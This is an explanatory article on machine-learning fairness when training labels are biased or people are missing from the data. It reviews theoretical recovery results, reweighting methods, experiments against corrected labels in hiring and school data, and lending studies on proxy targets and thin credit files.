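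Equalized odds does better when qualified people are missing from the data and nobody is mislabelled. Everyone in Group B with a negative label is then unqualified, so the data give the correct false positive rate for the best rule. Blum and Stangl show that, in this case, equalized odds recovers the best rule under the same conditions as equal opportunity.

Demographic parity can recover the correct model when labels are flipped but nobody is missing from the data. Blum and Stangl call it inadequate for both missing people and flipped labels, but their counterexample involves missing people, and the claim is too broad for flipped labels. When a manager marks somebody down, that person stays in the data, so the share of Group B that a rule approves doesn't change. In the hiring example, the correct model approves half of each group whatever the managers wrote. It also has the fewest recorded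 errors among the models that satisfy parity, so demographic parity selects it. When nobody is missing, Sharma and Deshpande's general conditions for demographic parity reduce to the limit on ν that applies to equal opportunity. *How to be fair?* also proves that label errors leave a model's gap in approval rates unchanged.

Missing people do change that gap. Suppose the managers rate everyone correctly, but half of the 500 qualified people in Group B never enter the data. The records then list 250 qualified and 500 unqualified people in Group B. An unconstrained classifier still learns the correct rule, because the test perfectly separates qualified from unqualified people. But that rule approves a third of Group B's records and half of Group A's, which violates demographic parity. The most accurate way to comply on these records is to approve, at random, 125 of the 500 people in Group B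 who failed the test. When the company then applies this model to all 1,000 people in Group B, it approves 625 of them, compared with 500 in Group A, and true accuracy falls from 100 percent to about 94 percent. *How to be fair?* proves that this overshoot is a general problem when the data lose positive cases from only one group. It suggests that some of the simulation results in *Unlocking Fairness* arose because the models drove the gap to zero on data where the fair model's gap was not zero.

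A developer can avoid the problem by measuring approval rates on a complete list of applicants, which requires no labels. In the same simulations, a model that did this still performed well as the number of missing people grew. Sharma and Deshpande also give conditions under which demographic parity can correct for missing people, but their derivation seems to rely on approval rates in the full population, so it doesn't help a developer who has only the incomplete data.

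The table summarizes what each method can do in Blum and Stangl's setting, assuming the inequalities hold where they apply. Reweighting, in the last row, gives Group B's positive records extra weight until positives make up the same share of each group.

| Method | Flipped labels | Missing qualified people | Flipped labels and missing people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Recovers | Recovers | Recovers |
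| Equalized odds | Fails | Recovers | Fails |
| Demographic parity, measured on the training data | Recovers | Fails | Generally fails |
| Reweighting | Recovers | Recovers | Can fail |

### Reweighting the records

Reweighting leaves the training procedure unconstrained and changes how much each record counts. In the hiring example, each of Group B's positives has to count four times. Blum and Stangl give a formula for this weight when the labels contain flips but nobody is missing. With a base rate of b in Group A, it is

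Z = [1 − b(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − b)],

and b = 0.5 and ν = 0.6 give 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The developer doesn't need to know ν in advance, because the difference between the groups' recorded base rates reveals it, provided that the true base rates are equal.

After reweighting, Group B's test-passers have the equivalent of 800 positive labels and 300 negative ones, so the classifier approves them. The weight does not have to be exact, because any weight above 1.5 makes the 200 positives outweigh the 300 negatives here.

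Misidentifying how the data became biased is more serious. Suppose Group B really contains 300 qualified and 900 unqualified people, but two thirds of the unqualified people are missing from the data and managers have labeled half of the qualified people as unqualified. The records then show 150 positives and 450 negatives, a base rate of 25 percent. This matches the true rate, so reweighting changes nothing. But if managers had mislabeled slightly more than half of the qualified people, an unconstrained classifier would reject all of them. Equal opportunity still recovers the correct rule in this example, which is adapted from Blum and Stangl.

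Jiang and Nachum's *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* arrives at reweighting from a more general starting point. They assume that the true labels satisfy the chosen fairness constraint exactly. The recorded labels are then the closest possible labels to the true ones that contain a given amount of bias, as if the people who assigned them were trying to be accurate but could not shake off a prejudice. ("Closest" refers to KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.) It follows that, for an outcome y and a person with features x,

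true probability of y ∝ recorded probability of y × exp[λ c(x, y)],

where c expresses the fairness constraint and λ the strength of the bias. For demographic parity, this amounts to multiplying the odds of a positive label by a fixed number within each group. Training on suitably weighted records is then equivalent to training on the true labels, though with a somewhat different mix of people.

Since nobody knows λ, the method finds it by trial and error. The developer trains a classifier and compares the groups' approval rates. If a group's rate is too low, the developer gives more weight to its positive records and less to its negative ones, then trains again. To test the method, Jiang and Nachum relabelled a random 20 percent of a set of handwritten digits as "2" and required the classifier to predict "2" for 10 percent of images, the true rate. Accuracy on the correct labels was 96 percent,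 compared with 88 percent without the correction. Using the true rate as the requirement helped a good deal.

They had no correct labels for the usual fairness datasets, so they measured errors against the recorded labels, which they assume are biased. By that measure, imposing demographic parity on a model that predicts which communities have high crime raised its error rate from 12 to 30 percent. If their assumption is right, some of that increase comes from correcting biased labels. Otherwise, the model became much less accurate.

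*How to be fair?* points out that a common form of reweighting is a remedy for people missing from the data, and reports that it did poorly against flipped labels in simulations. Blum and Stangl prove that reweighting does recover from flipped labels. The results probably differ because Blum and Stangl's model has no borderline cases. Suppose both groups have a true base rate of 20 percent and managers wrongly label 60 percent of the qualified people in Group B as unqualified. The reweighting formula gives a weight of about 2.9, and the reweighted classifier approves people in Group B only if their true chance of being qualified is above about 65 percent, rather than 50 percent. This higher threshold does no harm if nobody falls between the two, as may be the case in Blum and Stangl's model, but a real applicant pool would probably include such people.

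### What happens outside the tidy world

Sharma and Deshpande relax the assumption that everyone is equally easy to classify. The theorem still holds if each person's chance of being qualified is at least 1 − η or at most η, rather than exactly 1 − η or η. For any data distribution, they also consider a classifier that may decline to decide about uncertain people, such as those whose chance of being qualified is between 20 and 80 percent. If the best such classifier satisfies equal opportunity among the people it decides about, then training with equal opportunity on the faulty records gives the same decisions for those people, under the same two inequalities. The guarantee doesn't cover the people it declines to decide about.

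*Social Bias Meets Data Bias* studies a firm that selects people by score thresholds. It finds that demographic parity and equal opportunity both continue to hold when the firm underestimates the disadvantaged group's qualifications. The thresholds may still change, and under mild conditions they are more sensitive to such errors with demographic parity than with equal opportunity. In some of the paper's scenarios, the constraint makes the firm better off.

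The assumption that the flips are unrelated to the features is harder to drop. Suppose the managers in the hiring example disliked one college, so they marked down all 300 of Group B's qualified people who went there and rated the other 200 correctly. If the data include the college, the classifier learns to approve the 200 and reject the 300, with no errors on the records. It also satisfies equal opportunity on the records, because it approves everyone with a positive label in both groups, so the constraint changes nothing and the 300 qualified people stay rejected. The gap in approval rates would violate demographic parity, but the company would still have no reason in the records to approve the 300 graduates ahead of the 500 people who failed the test, since nobody in either set has a positive label. *How to be fair?* similarly warns that in health care, a correction that changes the wrong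 patients' labels can take a model further from the truth.

Blum and Stangl also assume unlimited data. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, simulated the case of missing positives to find out how much data the result needs in practice. They gave Group B a fifth of the population, set η to 40 percent and trained a small model with only seven parameters under equalized odds. Then they counted how often its decisions on unbiased test cases matched those of the best rule:

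| Training examples | Average agreement with the best rule |
|---|---|
| 300 | 84% |
| 3,000 | 94% |
| 30,000 | 98% |

With 300 examples and 90 percent of Group B's positives missing, agreement within Group B was only about 64 percent. With 3,000 examples, the unconstrained model was closer to the best rule whenever 20 percent or fewer of the positives were missing. A constraint adds some instability, which can outweigh the correction when the dataset is small and the bias is mild. Larger models would presumably need even more data. In another simulation, with 30,000 training examples, Akpinar and colleagues allowed the true base rates to differ, and the constrained model generally failed to recover the best rule.

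### Do these results assume what is in dispute?

The obvious objection is that someone who already believes in equal base rates doesn't need a theorem to conclude that the records are biased, and someone who doubts it has no reason to accept the correction. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes the qualities people really have from those the data record, and describes two assumptions about how they are related. The first is that the data reflect reality, so observed differences between groups are real, and anyone who accepts this will see a fairness constraint as a distortion. The second is that the groups are equal underneath, so observed differences come from how the data were made, and anyone who accepts this will see the constraint as a repair.

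Each recovery result depends on some version of the latter assumption. Blum and Stangl assume equal base rates, and Jiang and Nachum assume that the true labels satisfy the constraint. Dutta and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, treat the data as a distorted version of ideal distributions on which fairness and accuracy need not conflict. But one can imagine an ideal distribution to suit almost any classifier, so it matters whether the chosen one describes the people to whom the model will be applied.

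Blum and Stangl concede that equal base rates may be unrealistic in some settings. They defend the assumption by pointing to crimes that different groups commit at similar rates but for which the police arrest them at very different rates. Outside evidence like this is the right kind of defence, but each use of the assumption needs its own. Their advice that equal opportunity is attractive even to a decision-maker who cares only about accuracy holds only where such evidence supports equal base rates.

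The data can sometimes rule out the assumption that true base rates are equal and label flips are random. *How to be fair?* proves that the recorded labels must satisfy a certain condition if both are true. In the hiring example, Group A's labels match the test perfectly, which fixes its base rate at 50 percent. Group B's true base rate could be anywhere from 20 percent, if no labels were flipped, to 50 percent, if everyone who passed the test is qualified. The two base rates can therefore be equal only in that last case. If only 400 people in Group B had passed the test, random flips could not have brought its base rate above 40 percent, and the company would have to give up either equal base rates or random flips.

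Passing this check proves little, since the labels may still be correct. If the assumed bias comes from missing people rather than flipped labels, no such check exists. *How to be fair?* shows that missing records can explain any difference between two groups' base rates. A recorded rate of 20 percent in Group B could come from a true rate of 50 percent if qualified people were a quarter as likely as unqualified people to enter the data. In general, many different corrections fit the same data.

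Besides equal base rates, *How to be fair?* considers another assumption that would justify a correction: people with the same features have the same chance of a positive outcome, whatever their group. All of Group A's test-passers are qualified, so on this assumption all of Group B's must be too, and the managers' low ratings were mistakes. Base rates can still differ, because one group may have more people who pass the test. In many disputes this assumption may be easier to defend than equal base rates, since employers can study whether a test works equally well for two groups. But it is false if the test really is a poor guide to Group B.

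Liou, in work presented at a symposium of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2026, aims to require less knowledge of how the labels were corrupted. The method still assumes an unbiased distribution whose labels have been corrupted at rates that depend on the group. It takes a minimax approach, looking for the model whose worst result across the possible patterns of corruption is least bad. Liou shows that this amounts to minimizing a "corrected risk", which is the error rate on the recorded labels minus a correction given by a formula. A developer can compute the corrected risk from the biased data alone. In experiments on partly artificial datasets, the method improved both accuracy and fairness on the unbiased distribution, compared with training without a constraint.

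A simple calculation for the hiring example (not Liou's formula) shows the appeal and limits of minimax reasoning. Suppose the company knows only that between 0 and 300 of the low ratings were mistaken. If it approves Group B's test-passers, its worst case is 300 errors, which occurs if the managers were right. If it rejects them, its worst case is 500 errors, which occurs if the managers were wrong about all 300. Approving is therefore safer, and the company needn't decide who was right. But if it has good reason to think that fewer than 100 of the ratings were mistaken, rejecting has the better worst case.

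## What happens when debiased models are tested against better labels?

According to the recovery theorem, a constraint can bring a model trained on faulty records closer to the truth. To check this by experiment, researchers need two labels for each person, a faulty one for training and a better one for testing. Very few datasets contain both, so researchers have corrupted good labels on purpose, collected biased guesses about outcomes they already knew, or used a randomized experiment to estimate which labels were wrong.

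### Corrupting good labels

In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan argue that fairness and accuracy can rise together when the test labels are correct. They tested this on simulated data, in which each person's true label was independent of group, and on COMPAS records, whose re-arrest labels they treated as correct and then corrupted at varying rates. They used the corrupted labels to train an ordinary classifier and three designed to achieve demographic parity, then scored each one against both the corrupted and the original labels.

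The fairer classifiers sometimes looked less accurate than the ordinary one when tested against the corrupted labels, but they were more accurate when tested against the original labels, and their lead grew with the amount of corruption. Wick and colleagues admit that this can look circular, because they assume that the truth is fair and then find that fair models come closer to it. They answer that a fair model need not be accurate, since a classifier that decides at random is also fair.

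In the COMPAS experiment, they first dropped cases until both groups had the same base rate. They also ran a more informative test, in which they kept the real difference in the test data. The fairness methods then lowered accuracy when label bias was low and raised it only when label bias was high. This fits the earlier hiring calculation, in which a constraint began to improve true accuracy once one sixth of the low ratings were mistaken.

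One conference reviewer of *Unlocking Fairness* doubted that its lesson was needed. The reviewer argued that most papers either assumed correct labels, so that a perfect classifier would be perfectly fair, or assumed biased labels, so that any accuracy lost was only accuracy on bad data. The reviewer worried that the paper was attacking a "straw man" and pointed out that Fish, Kun and Lelkes had already tested fair classifiers on simulated label bias. After reading the authors' reply, the reviewer conceded that the field might be more confused about label bias than the review had acknowledged. The logical point was probably not new in 2019, but the paper's experiments showed how the result changes with the amount of bias.

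### Guesses about exam results

Simulated errors may be too simple, so Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, wanted mistakes that real people had made. They used public data on high school students and took passing or failing an exam as the fair label. Every student sat the exam, so the data had no selective labels, and teachers usually mark exams by set rules. They then asked people to guess how the students had done.

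Lenders (2024), in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*, describes the procedure in full. Each participant saw eight students, with eight facts about each and a typically male or female name, and had to rank them and predict their grades. Some participants first saw material that encouraged a stereotype, such as three sample students of whom the two boys had low grades and the girl a high one. Lenders marked the two lowest-ranked students in each set as failing and the two highest as passing. The other four kept their real results. This produced biased labels for 428 girls and 428 boys:

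| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam | 84% | 81% |
| Biased label is "pass" | 76% | 58% |
| Labelled "fail", among those who passed | 15% | 30% |
| Labelled "pass", among those who failed | 25% | 9% |

These errors are more complicated than the ones in Blum and Stangl's model because they affect both groups, run in both directions and depend on the students' habits. Participants often marked down students who drank heavily or studied little, and most of these students were boys. Among the heaviest drinkers, participants wrongly failed 37 percent of the girls and 34 percent of the boys. Some of the bias against boys therefore came from a stereotype about drinking, and a model can learn that stereotype without knowing anyone's sex.

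Lenders trained models on the biased labels with four debiasing methods and tested them on the exam results. Two methods narrowed the gap between boys and girls but made the predictions less accurate than no debiasing. One was "massaging", which changes some girls' training labels from pass to fail and some boys' from fail to pass until the rates match. The other trains a model under demographic parity, which requires boys and girls to be predicted to pass at equal rates. Both methods had looked effective on the biased labels. Lenders calls their effect "window dressing", since boys and girls pass at equal rates but the students who pass are not necessarily the right ones. A third method, which looks for individual cases of discrimination by comparing similar people, did better, especially when combined with logistic regression, a simple standard classifier.

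The counts behind the table suggest why massaging failed. To equalize the biased labels, it has to change 38 girls' labels to "fail" and 38 boys' labels to "pass". Of the girls labelled "pass", 95 percent really had passed, so if the method chose at random, about 36 of the 38 changes to girls' labels would be mistakes. Of the boys labelled "fail", 58 percent had passed, so about 22 of the 38 changes to boys' labels would be corrections. The training labels would then contain about 28 more errors than before. Massaging actually picks the cases nearest the decision boundary, so the real damage should be smaller. Passing 76 more boys and leaving the girls' labels alone would also equalize the rates, and even with random choices it would remove about 13 errors. Massaging has the levelling-down problem again because it changes girls' labels that were mostly right.

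Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, tested ten debiasing methods on data from the same students, using neural networks and five random splits of the data. They found the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy when they scored the models against the biased labels. When they used the exam results instead, accuracy rose as the models became fairer, and the methods that had looked best on the biased labels tended to do worse.

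The rise in accuracy could come from passing more boys, even if a method is bad at telling which boys deserve to pass. Because 83 percent of the students passed, a model that passes everyone is right 83 percent of the time and has no gap between boys and girls. This may partly explain why Defrance and colleagues found fairness and accuracy rising together, while Lenders found that two methods lost accuracy. A model that predicted every exam result correctly would be only 79 percent accurate on the biased labels.

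An exam result is a very reliable record of who passed, and certainly better than a stranger's guess from eight facts. It doesn't correct for unequal chances to prepare, such as private lessons, and Lenders warns against using the data for that purpose. Defrance and colleagues call the exam labels "unbiased" to distinguish them from the guesses, but they think some bias probably remains. The biased labels are the weaker part of the experiment, because the participants were not teachers, nothing depended on their guesses, and the researchers had deliberately primed some of them. There were also only 856 students, so a difference of 1 percentage point is about nine people.

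### Lowering grades and removing students

In *No evaluation without fair representation*, Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025) went back to adding errors by computer, but used real data and more than one kind of bias. They used the school data and records of about 14,700 students on two online courses, one in a technical subject and one in social science. They chose these because men and women passed at nearly the same rate, and they treated the original records as the truth. Men were the disadvantaged group in every experiment.

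To create label bias, they lowered men's scores and then applied the usual pass mark:

biased score = S − β × A × s + noise,

where S is the real score, A is 1 for men and 0 for women, s is half the range of scores, and β is the strength of the bias. If grades run from 0 to 20, a β of 0.3 takes three marks off every boy. A boy who scored 12 drops to about 9 and fails.

They created selection bias by removing people from the training data without changing any labels. In "self-selection", men with low scores were the most likely to be removed, as when only the strongest members of a group apply for a job. In "malicious selection", they removed men who had passed and women who had failed. They also tried removing men at random, which had almost no effect beyond shrinking the dataset.

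The researchers trained models at ten levels of bias, applied eight debiasing methods, and tested the results on the original data. In the table, "strong gain" means a method came close to a model trained on the original data, "no gain" means its effect was mostly neutral or negative, and "harm" means it added substantial unfairness.

| Method | Label bias | Malicious selection | Self-selection |
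|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting the training data | Gain | Strong gain | Strong gain |
| Massaging the training labels | Gain | Harm | Harm |
| Hiding sex from the model | Gain | Strong gain | Strong gain |
| Adjusting outputs for equalized odds | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Adjusting outputs for a calibrated version of equalized odds | No gain | Harm | Harm |
| Reject option with demographic parity | Strong gain | Harm | Harm |
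| Reject option with equal opportunity | Mixed | Mixed | Harm |
| Reject option with average odds | Mixed | Mixed | No gain |

The reject option works on a finished model. It finds the people about whom the model is least certain and changes their results, from fail to pass for men and from pass to fail for women, until the chosen fairness measure is satisfied. (Average odds is a looser form of equalized odds.)

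This method did best against moderate and strong label bias when the goal was demographic parity. As in the hiring example, equal pass rates remain nearly the right target despite the label errors. The way Legast and colleagues created the bias probably helped too. A fixed deduction fails the men whose real scores were just above the pass mark, and the model tends to be uncertain about these men. The mistakes participants made in Lenders's experiment did not follow such a regular pattern.

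When selection bias creates a gap between groups, closing that gap can lower a model's true accuracy and create a new gap in the full population. Suppose 500 of 1,000 applicants are qualified in each of two groups, and someone removes half of Group B's qualified people and half of Group A's unqualified people. Each group now has 750 people. A perfect model approves 500 of them in A and 250 in B, a gap that comes entirely from the missing people. To close it, a developer might reject 125 qualified people in A and approve 125 unqualified people in B. Among the full 2,000 applicants, the adjusted model would then approve 375 people in A and 625 in B, and true accuracy would fall from 100 to 87.5 percent. Legast and colleagues found this kind of reversal under malicious selection, and it grew as the bias increased.

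Self-selection causes a different failure. Once the weaker men drop out, the remaining men look better than the women, and a correct model would pass more of them. The reject option can change results only in men's favour, so it can't narrow that gap and may well widen it.

Results on the biased labels were again a poor predictor of results on the original ones. In the technical course with label bias, two versions of the reject option did best on the original labels but scored poorly on the biased ones. Massaging, hiding sex and adjusting for equalized odds scored well on the biased labels but were far less accurate on the original ones. Hiding sex did poorly because men made up 82 percent of that course. Without sex as an input, a model learns mostly from men's lowered grades and applies the same harsh standard to everyone.

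Selection bias often did little harm. When the features predicted results well and the dataset was large, an ordinary model learned nearly the right rule unless the bias was extreme. The main problem was that the biased test data made the model look unfair. When Legast and colleagues removed the most useful features, the model relied more on sex, and selection bias did more damage. Training on women alone then sometimes gave a fairer and more accurate model than training on women plus a distorted sample of men.

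Legast and colleagues conclude that debiasing involves no trade-off between fairness and accuracy, assuming that groups are equal in a fair world. They chose their data to fit this assumption. They left the full school dataset out of their comparison of debiasing methods because the pass rate was 5.7 points lower for boys than for girls. Instead, they used a version in which they had deleted passing girls at random until the rates matched. This is reasonable if the aim is to learn which method best corrects a known error. But equal pass rates were then close to correct from the start, so the study can't show how these methods perform when groups really differ.

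### Correcting for a known error rate

*ProbLog4Fairness* does include such a case. Its method builds the suspected label error into training and sets no target for the gap between groups. The classifier estimates h, the chance that a person's true label is positive. Training then compares the recorded label with

P(recorded positive) = h × (1 − ν) + (1 − h) × μ,

where ν is the chance that a true positive becomes a recorded negative, and μ is the chance of the opposite error. Both can differ by group. In the hiring example, 40 percent of Group B's test-passers have positive labels. If the developer sets ν to 0.6 and μ to zero, h comes out at 100 percent and the company approves them all. The estimate of ν needn't be exact, since any value above 0.2 puts h above one half. If the managers were right, however, the same setting would make the company approve 300 unqualified people.

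The researchers simulated data in which the groups truly differed and some labels were also biased. Given the correct error rates, their method removed the gap due to bias and kept the real one. The demographic parity methods forced the whole gap to zero. Small mistakes in the error rates had little effect on the researchers' method.

On Lenders's school data, the method predicted exam results better than massaging or a parity adjustment did, although both scored better on the biased labels. The method had the advantage of being given the error rates, which the researchers could know only because they had both sets of labels. A version that assumed nobody had wrongly received a "pass" did better still. The researchers suspect they could not estimate that kind of error well because only 149 students had failed.

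The researchers also used photographs of celebrities, for which another team had cleaned up the label "mouth slightly open". Training on the cleaned labels instead of the originals improved the F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed cases, by about 10 percent. Correcting the original labels for error rates achieved part of that improvement. This correction worked much better when the researchers let the error rate depend on smiling, blur and high cheekbones together rather than on only one of them.

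### Résumés that differ only in age

Job applicants don't all take a common exam, so Sariola and colleagues used the next best evidence, the audit study mentioned earlier, which sent about 40,000 fictitious résumés to more than 13,000 job openings in 11 US cities. Employers called back 19 percent of the younger applicants (about age 30) and 14 percent of the older ones (about 50 or 65). Since the résumés were comparable, this difference measures discrimination.

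The audit shows how large the bias was, but not which applicants it affected. To estimate that, Sariola and colleagues trained a model to predict callbacks and ran it on each résumé twice, once with a younger applicant's age and once with an older applicant's. The difference between the two predictions is the estimated effect of age for that résumé. They then removed callbacks from younger applicants who seemed to have received them because of their age, and gave the same number to older applicants, until the two groups' callback rates matched. For older applicants, the published algorithm picks those with the smallest estimated effect of age, which seems backwards and may be a misprint. Based on the totals for the whole dataset, this method changes about 410 labels in each age group, or 2 percent of all labels.

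Next, they trained classifiers to imitate the employers and call back the top 16 percent of applicants. They debiased the training data in a standard way, by deleting rejected older applicants until both age groups had the same callback rate. They judged fairness by the false positive rate, the share of applicants labelled "no callback" whom the classifier would call back. The table shows the younger group's rate minus the older group's for a random forest, one type of classifier. A positive number means the classifier favours younger applicants.

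| Training data | Test labels | Difference in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.8 points |
| Equal callback rates by deletion | Original | −3.1 points |
| Equal callback rates by deletion | Repaired | 4.2 points |
| Repaired labels | Repaired | 1.7 points |

By the usual test, deletion seemed to remove the bias against older applicants and even to favour them slightly. When tested on the repaired labels, the same classifiers still favoured younger applicants, by 4.2 points for the random forest and 9.5 points for a neural network. Training on repaired labels reduced the random forest's disparity by 60 percent.

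When Sariola and colleagues doubled the discrimination in the data, the standard test became less accurate. It measured a disparity of −3.8 points, compared with 13.3 points on the repaired labels. They also resampled the data to make younger applicants much more likely to speak Spanish, a skill that employers valued. At the most extreme setting, a neural network appeared to favour older applicants by 11 points on the original labels and younger ones by 27 points on the repaired labels.

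The evidence that the usual test misleads is good because the audit made the two age groups equal by design, rather than relying on an assumption about real applicants. The exact sizes of the effects are less certain, because they depend on which 2 percent of labels the method changed, and in the most successful case the same method repaired both the training and the test labels. The classifiers also predicted callbacks poorly. Given one applicant who got a callback and one who didn't, they ranked the one who got it higher only about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. A simpler check would be to compare the shares of younger and older applicants that a classifier selects from the audit résumés, which should be equal whichever labels were wrong.

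Even a perfect repair would recover only the callbacks that employers would have made without age discrimination. Sariola and colleagues note that they have no ground truth about the quality of applicants. The applicants were fictitious, so their job performance can't be measured. The better labels here are therefore fairer decisions rather than outcomes such as exam results.

### Applying the results elsewhere

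These experiments show that a debiased model can be more accurate than it appears on biased records, and that a model can pass a fairness test on those records while still discriminating. They are good reason to distrust rankings of debiasing methods that rely on recorded labels alone. A particular bank or hospital can't use them to determine whether its records are wrong. In each experiment, the researchers knew how the labels had gone wrong or had designed the groups to be equal, and choosing the best method depended on that knowledge. For example, the reject option with demographic parity worked best when grades had been lowered, but was among the worst methods when people were missing from the data.

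An organization may not need better labels for everyone, however. In the hiring example, approving Group B's test-passers improves true accuracy if more than one sixth of the 300 low ratings were mistaken. Suppose the company gave a work trial to 50 of those 300 people, chosen at random, and found that 25 were qualified. It would estimate that 50 percent of the low ratings were mistaken, with a margin of error of about 14 points. That is far enough above one sixth to justify approving all of Group B's test-passers, and the company would have checked only 50 of 2,000 people.

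## What do studies of lending show?

Lenders find out whether their borrowers repay, so lending seems like an easy case for a predictive model. A credit score such as VantageScore or FICO predicts how likely a person is to fall at least 90 days behind on a payment, usually within two years. The developer trains a model on past credit reports and converts the predicted odds into a number (between 300 and 850 for VantageScore). Lenders use the number to decide whom to approve and what to charge.

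These records can fail in three ways, and each needs a different remedy. A missed payment may be the wrong thing to predict. The lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Credit files also hold less useful information about some groups than about others, which is a problem with the features, not the label.

### When default is the wrong target

*Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) studies a British lender whose average first loan was £290 for five and a half months, at an annual rate of 663 percent. Examiners in the company's branches decided whether to approve each new applicant. They earned a bonus that rose with the number of loans they made and fell with the number that defaulted in the first few months. The company would have struggled to reward them for long-run results because 62 percent of examiners left within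 six months.

Early default is a poor predictor of this company's profit. Most of the profit came from customers who topped up their loans over the next year or two, and repayment of the first loan explained only about a quarter of the variation in long-run profit. Although 35 percent of first loans ended in default, the average borrower paid the company £267 more than they had borrowed.

Dobbie and colleagues tested whether examiners were too strict with some groups by measuring the profit on applicants who only just got a loan. Average profit across all borrowers would be misleading, because one group may contain more very safe customers. The company assigned new applicants to examiners by rotation, and some examiners were more lenient than others. If a lenient and a strict examiner each see 1,000 similar applicants, and the lenient one makes 700 loans while the strict one makes 600, any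 difference in total profit comes from the extra 100 loans. Dividing that difference by 100 gives the profit per borderline applicant. If that profit differs between groups, the company could earn more by lending to more people in the more profitable group and fewer in the other.

| Borderline applicants | Long-run profit per borrower | First loans that default |
|---|---|---|
| Born in the UK | £197 | 45.3% |
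| Immigrants | £767 | 42.8% |
| Younger | £340 | 49.5% |
| Older | £688 | 35.1% |

The differences in profit are statistically significant for immigration status and age but not for sex, and none of the differences in default are significant. Judged by profit, the examiners were far too strict with immigrants and older people, but they showed no clear bias when judged by default, the outcome that determined their bonus. The estimates are rough. The extra profit on immigrants could plausibly be anywhere from £230 to £910, and the 14-point gap in default between younger and older applicants has a margin of error of about 20 points, so the default data can't rule out some bias.

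Dobbie and colleagues found that immigrants and older people were more likely to default early than other applicants who were equally profitable in the long run. They suspect that these groups had less cash to absorb a sudden expense, but they could not test this. An examiner trying to avoid early defaults would turn such people away. Prejudice is an unlikely explanation, since immigrants usually saw an examiner of the same background.

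Dobbie and colleagues then trained a machine learning model on long-run profit. They calculated what would have happened if the model had rejected some of the borrowers approved by the most lenient fifth of examiners. The next most lenient fifth rejected 8.5 percentage points more applicants and earned £29 less per applicant, which is worse than rejecting people at random. With the same number of extra rejections, the model would have earned £38 more per applicant, or £33 more without using nationality, age or gender. Across all applicants, they estimate that the model would raise profit by 21 percent, with no sign of bias against any of the groups. The 21 percent is less certain than the other figures because it assumes the model's predictions are right for people who never got a loan.

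This is the clearest case in lending of a correction that also increases profit, and it required a better label rather than a fairness constraint. A constraint might have captured some of the gain, since replacing 100 borderline UK-born borrowers with 100 borderline immigrants would have earned the company about £57,000 more. The number of early defaults would have been about the same, so a developer who tested only on default would have seen almost no benefit. Unlike a constraint, a model trained on profit can also identify which immigrants will be profitable.

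The company's target is long-run profit, but a regulator might choose a different one, such as borrower welfare. A customer who keeps topping up a loan at these rates is profitable for the company but may be getting poorer. Dobbie and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the loans leave borrowers better off. If the target is borrower welfare, profit is another proxy, and it could be biased in the opposite direction.

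### Applicants who never get a loan

A bank can have correct labels for all its borrowers and still learn the wrong default rate for applicants. Suppose 200 applicants from Group B have a credit score of 600. A loan officer learns in interviews that 100 of them have steady jobs, which their credit files do not show. These 100 each have a 10 percent chance of default, and the other 100 each have a 30 percent chance. The officer lends only to the applicants with steady jobs, so the bank's records show a 10 percent default rate for Group B at this score. A model trained on those records will predict 10 percent for all 200 applicants, but the true rate is 20 percent.

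*Fairness in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann, 2021) describes an argument by Liu and others that training on previously accepted applicants leads lenders to overestimate the creditworthiness of some groups. If Group B were one of those groups, a developer who saw few approvals in it and raised its approval rate would add to the error.

Lenders often leave rejected applicants out of the data. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used credit reports to recover some of the missing information about US mortgage applicants. More than 90 percent of applicants had some other form of credit, so the researchers could check whether a rejected applicant later fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan. This is a proxy for how the person would have treated a mortgage, and its accuracy depends on how default is defined. Counting every late card payment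 would catch more people who would default on a mortgage, but also many who would not.

Their other method uses the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law under which regulators examine how well banks serve their local communities, including poorer areas. Banks lend more freely just before an examination. If a bank makes 10 extra loans then and later has 3 extra defaults, the default rate among its borderline applicants is about 30 percent. Blattner and Nelson estimated that borderline minority borrowers defaulted 6.9 percent of the time and other borderline borrowers 6.3 percent. If banks had held minority applicants to a stricter standard, the minority rate should have been lower.

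Comparisons of lenient and strict lenders only provide information about applicants near the cut-off for approval. They can show whether a bank should approve slightly more applicants from one group, but not whether it should approve many more, because they don't show how applicants far below the cut-off would have behaved.

Researchers can also choose a label that exists for everybody. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) uses survey data from East Africa in which the label is whether a person has a bank account. This avoids the problem of missing labels for rejected borrowers, but a rural respondent may lack an account because there is no branch nearby, which has little to do with creditworthiness. The paper warns that unfairness measured on account ownership may differ from unfairness measured on default.

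### Thin credit files

Blattner and Nelson mainly study a different problem, which is that credit scores predict default less accurately for some groups than for others. The AUC is the chance that a score ranks a mortgage applicant who later defaults as riskier than one who does not. It was 7 percent lower among minority applicants than among others, and 9 percent lower in the poorest quarter of applicants than in the rest.

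A better-designed model might reduce the difference in accuracy if the existing scores fit the majority at the expense of everyone else. Blattner and Nelson tested this by training their own models on about 365,000 applicants, using up to 219 facts from each credit report. They tried a separate model for each group, then reweighted the data so that both groups counted equally. Neither change affected the difference much. Reweighting can correct for mislabelled or missing cases, as in the hiring example, but here it only gave more weight to files that contained too little information.

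Credit files explained about half of the difference. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. They were also about twice as likely to have a serious default on file, and scores are less accurate for people who do. The rest of the difference was concentrated among people with no past default. Blattner and Nelson think their incomes may be less stable, which would make a first default harder to predict from any file.

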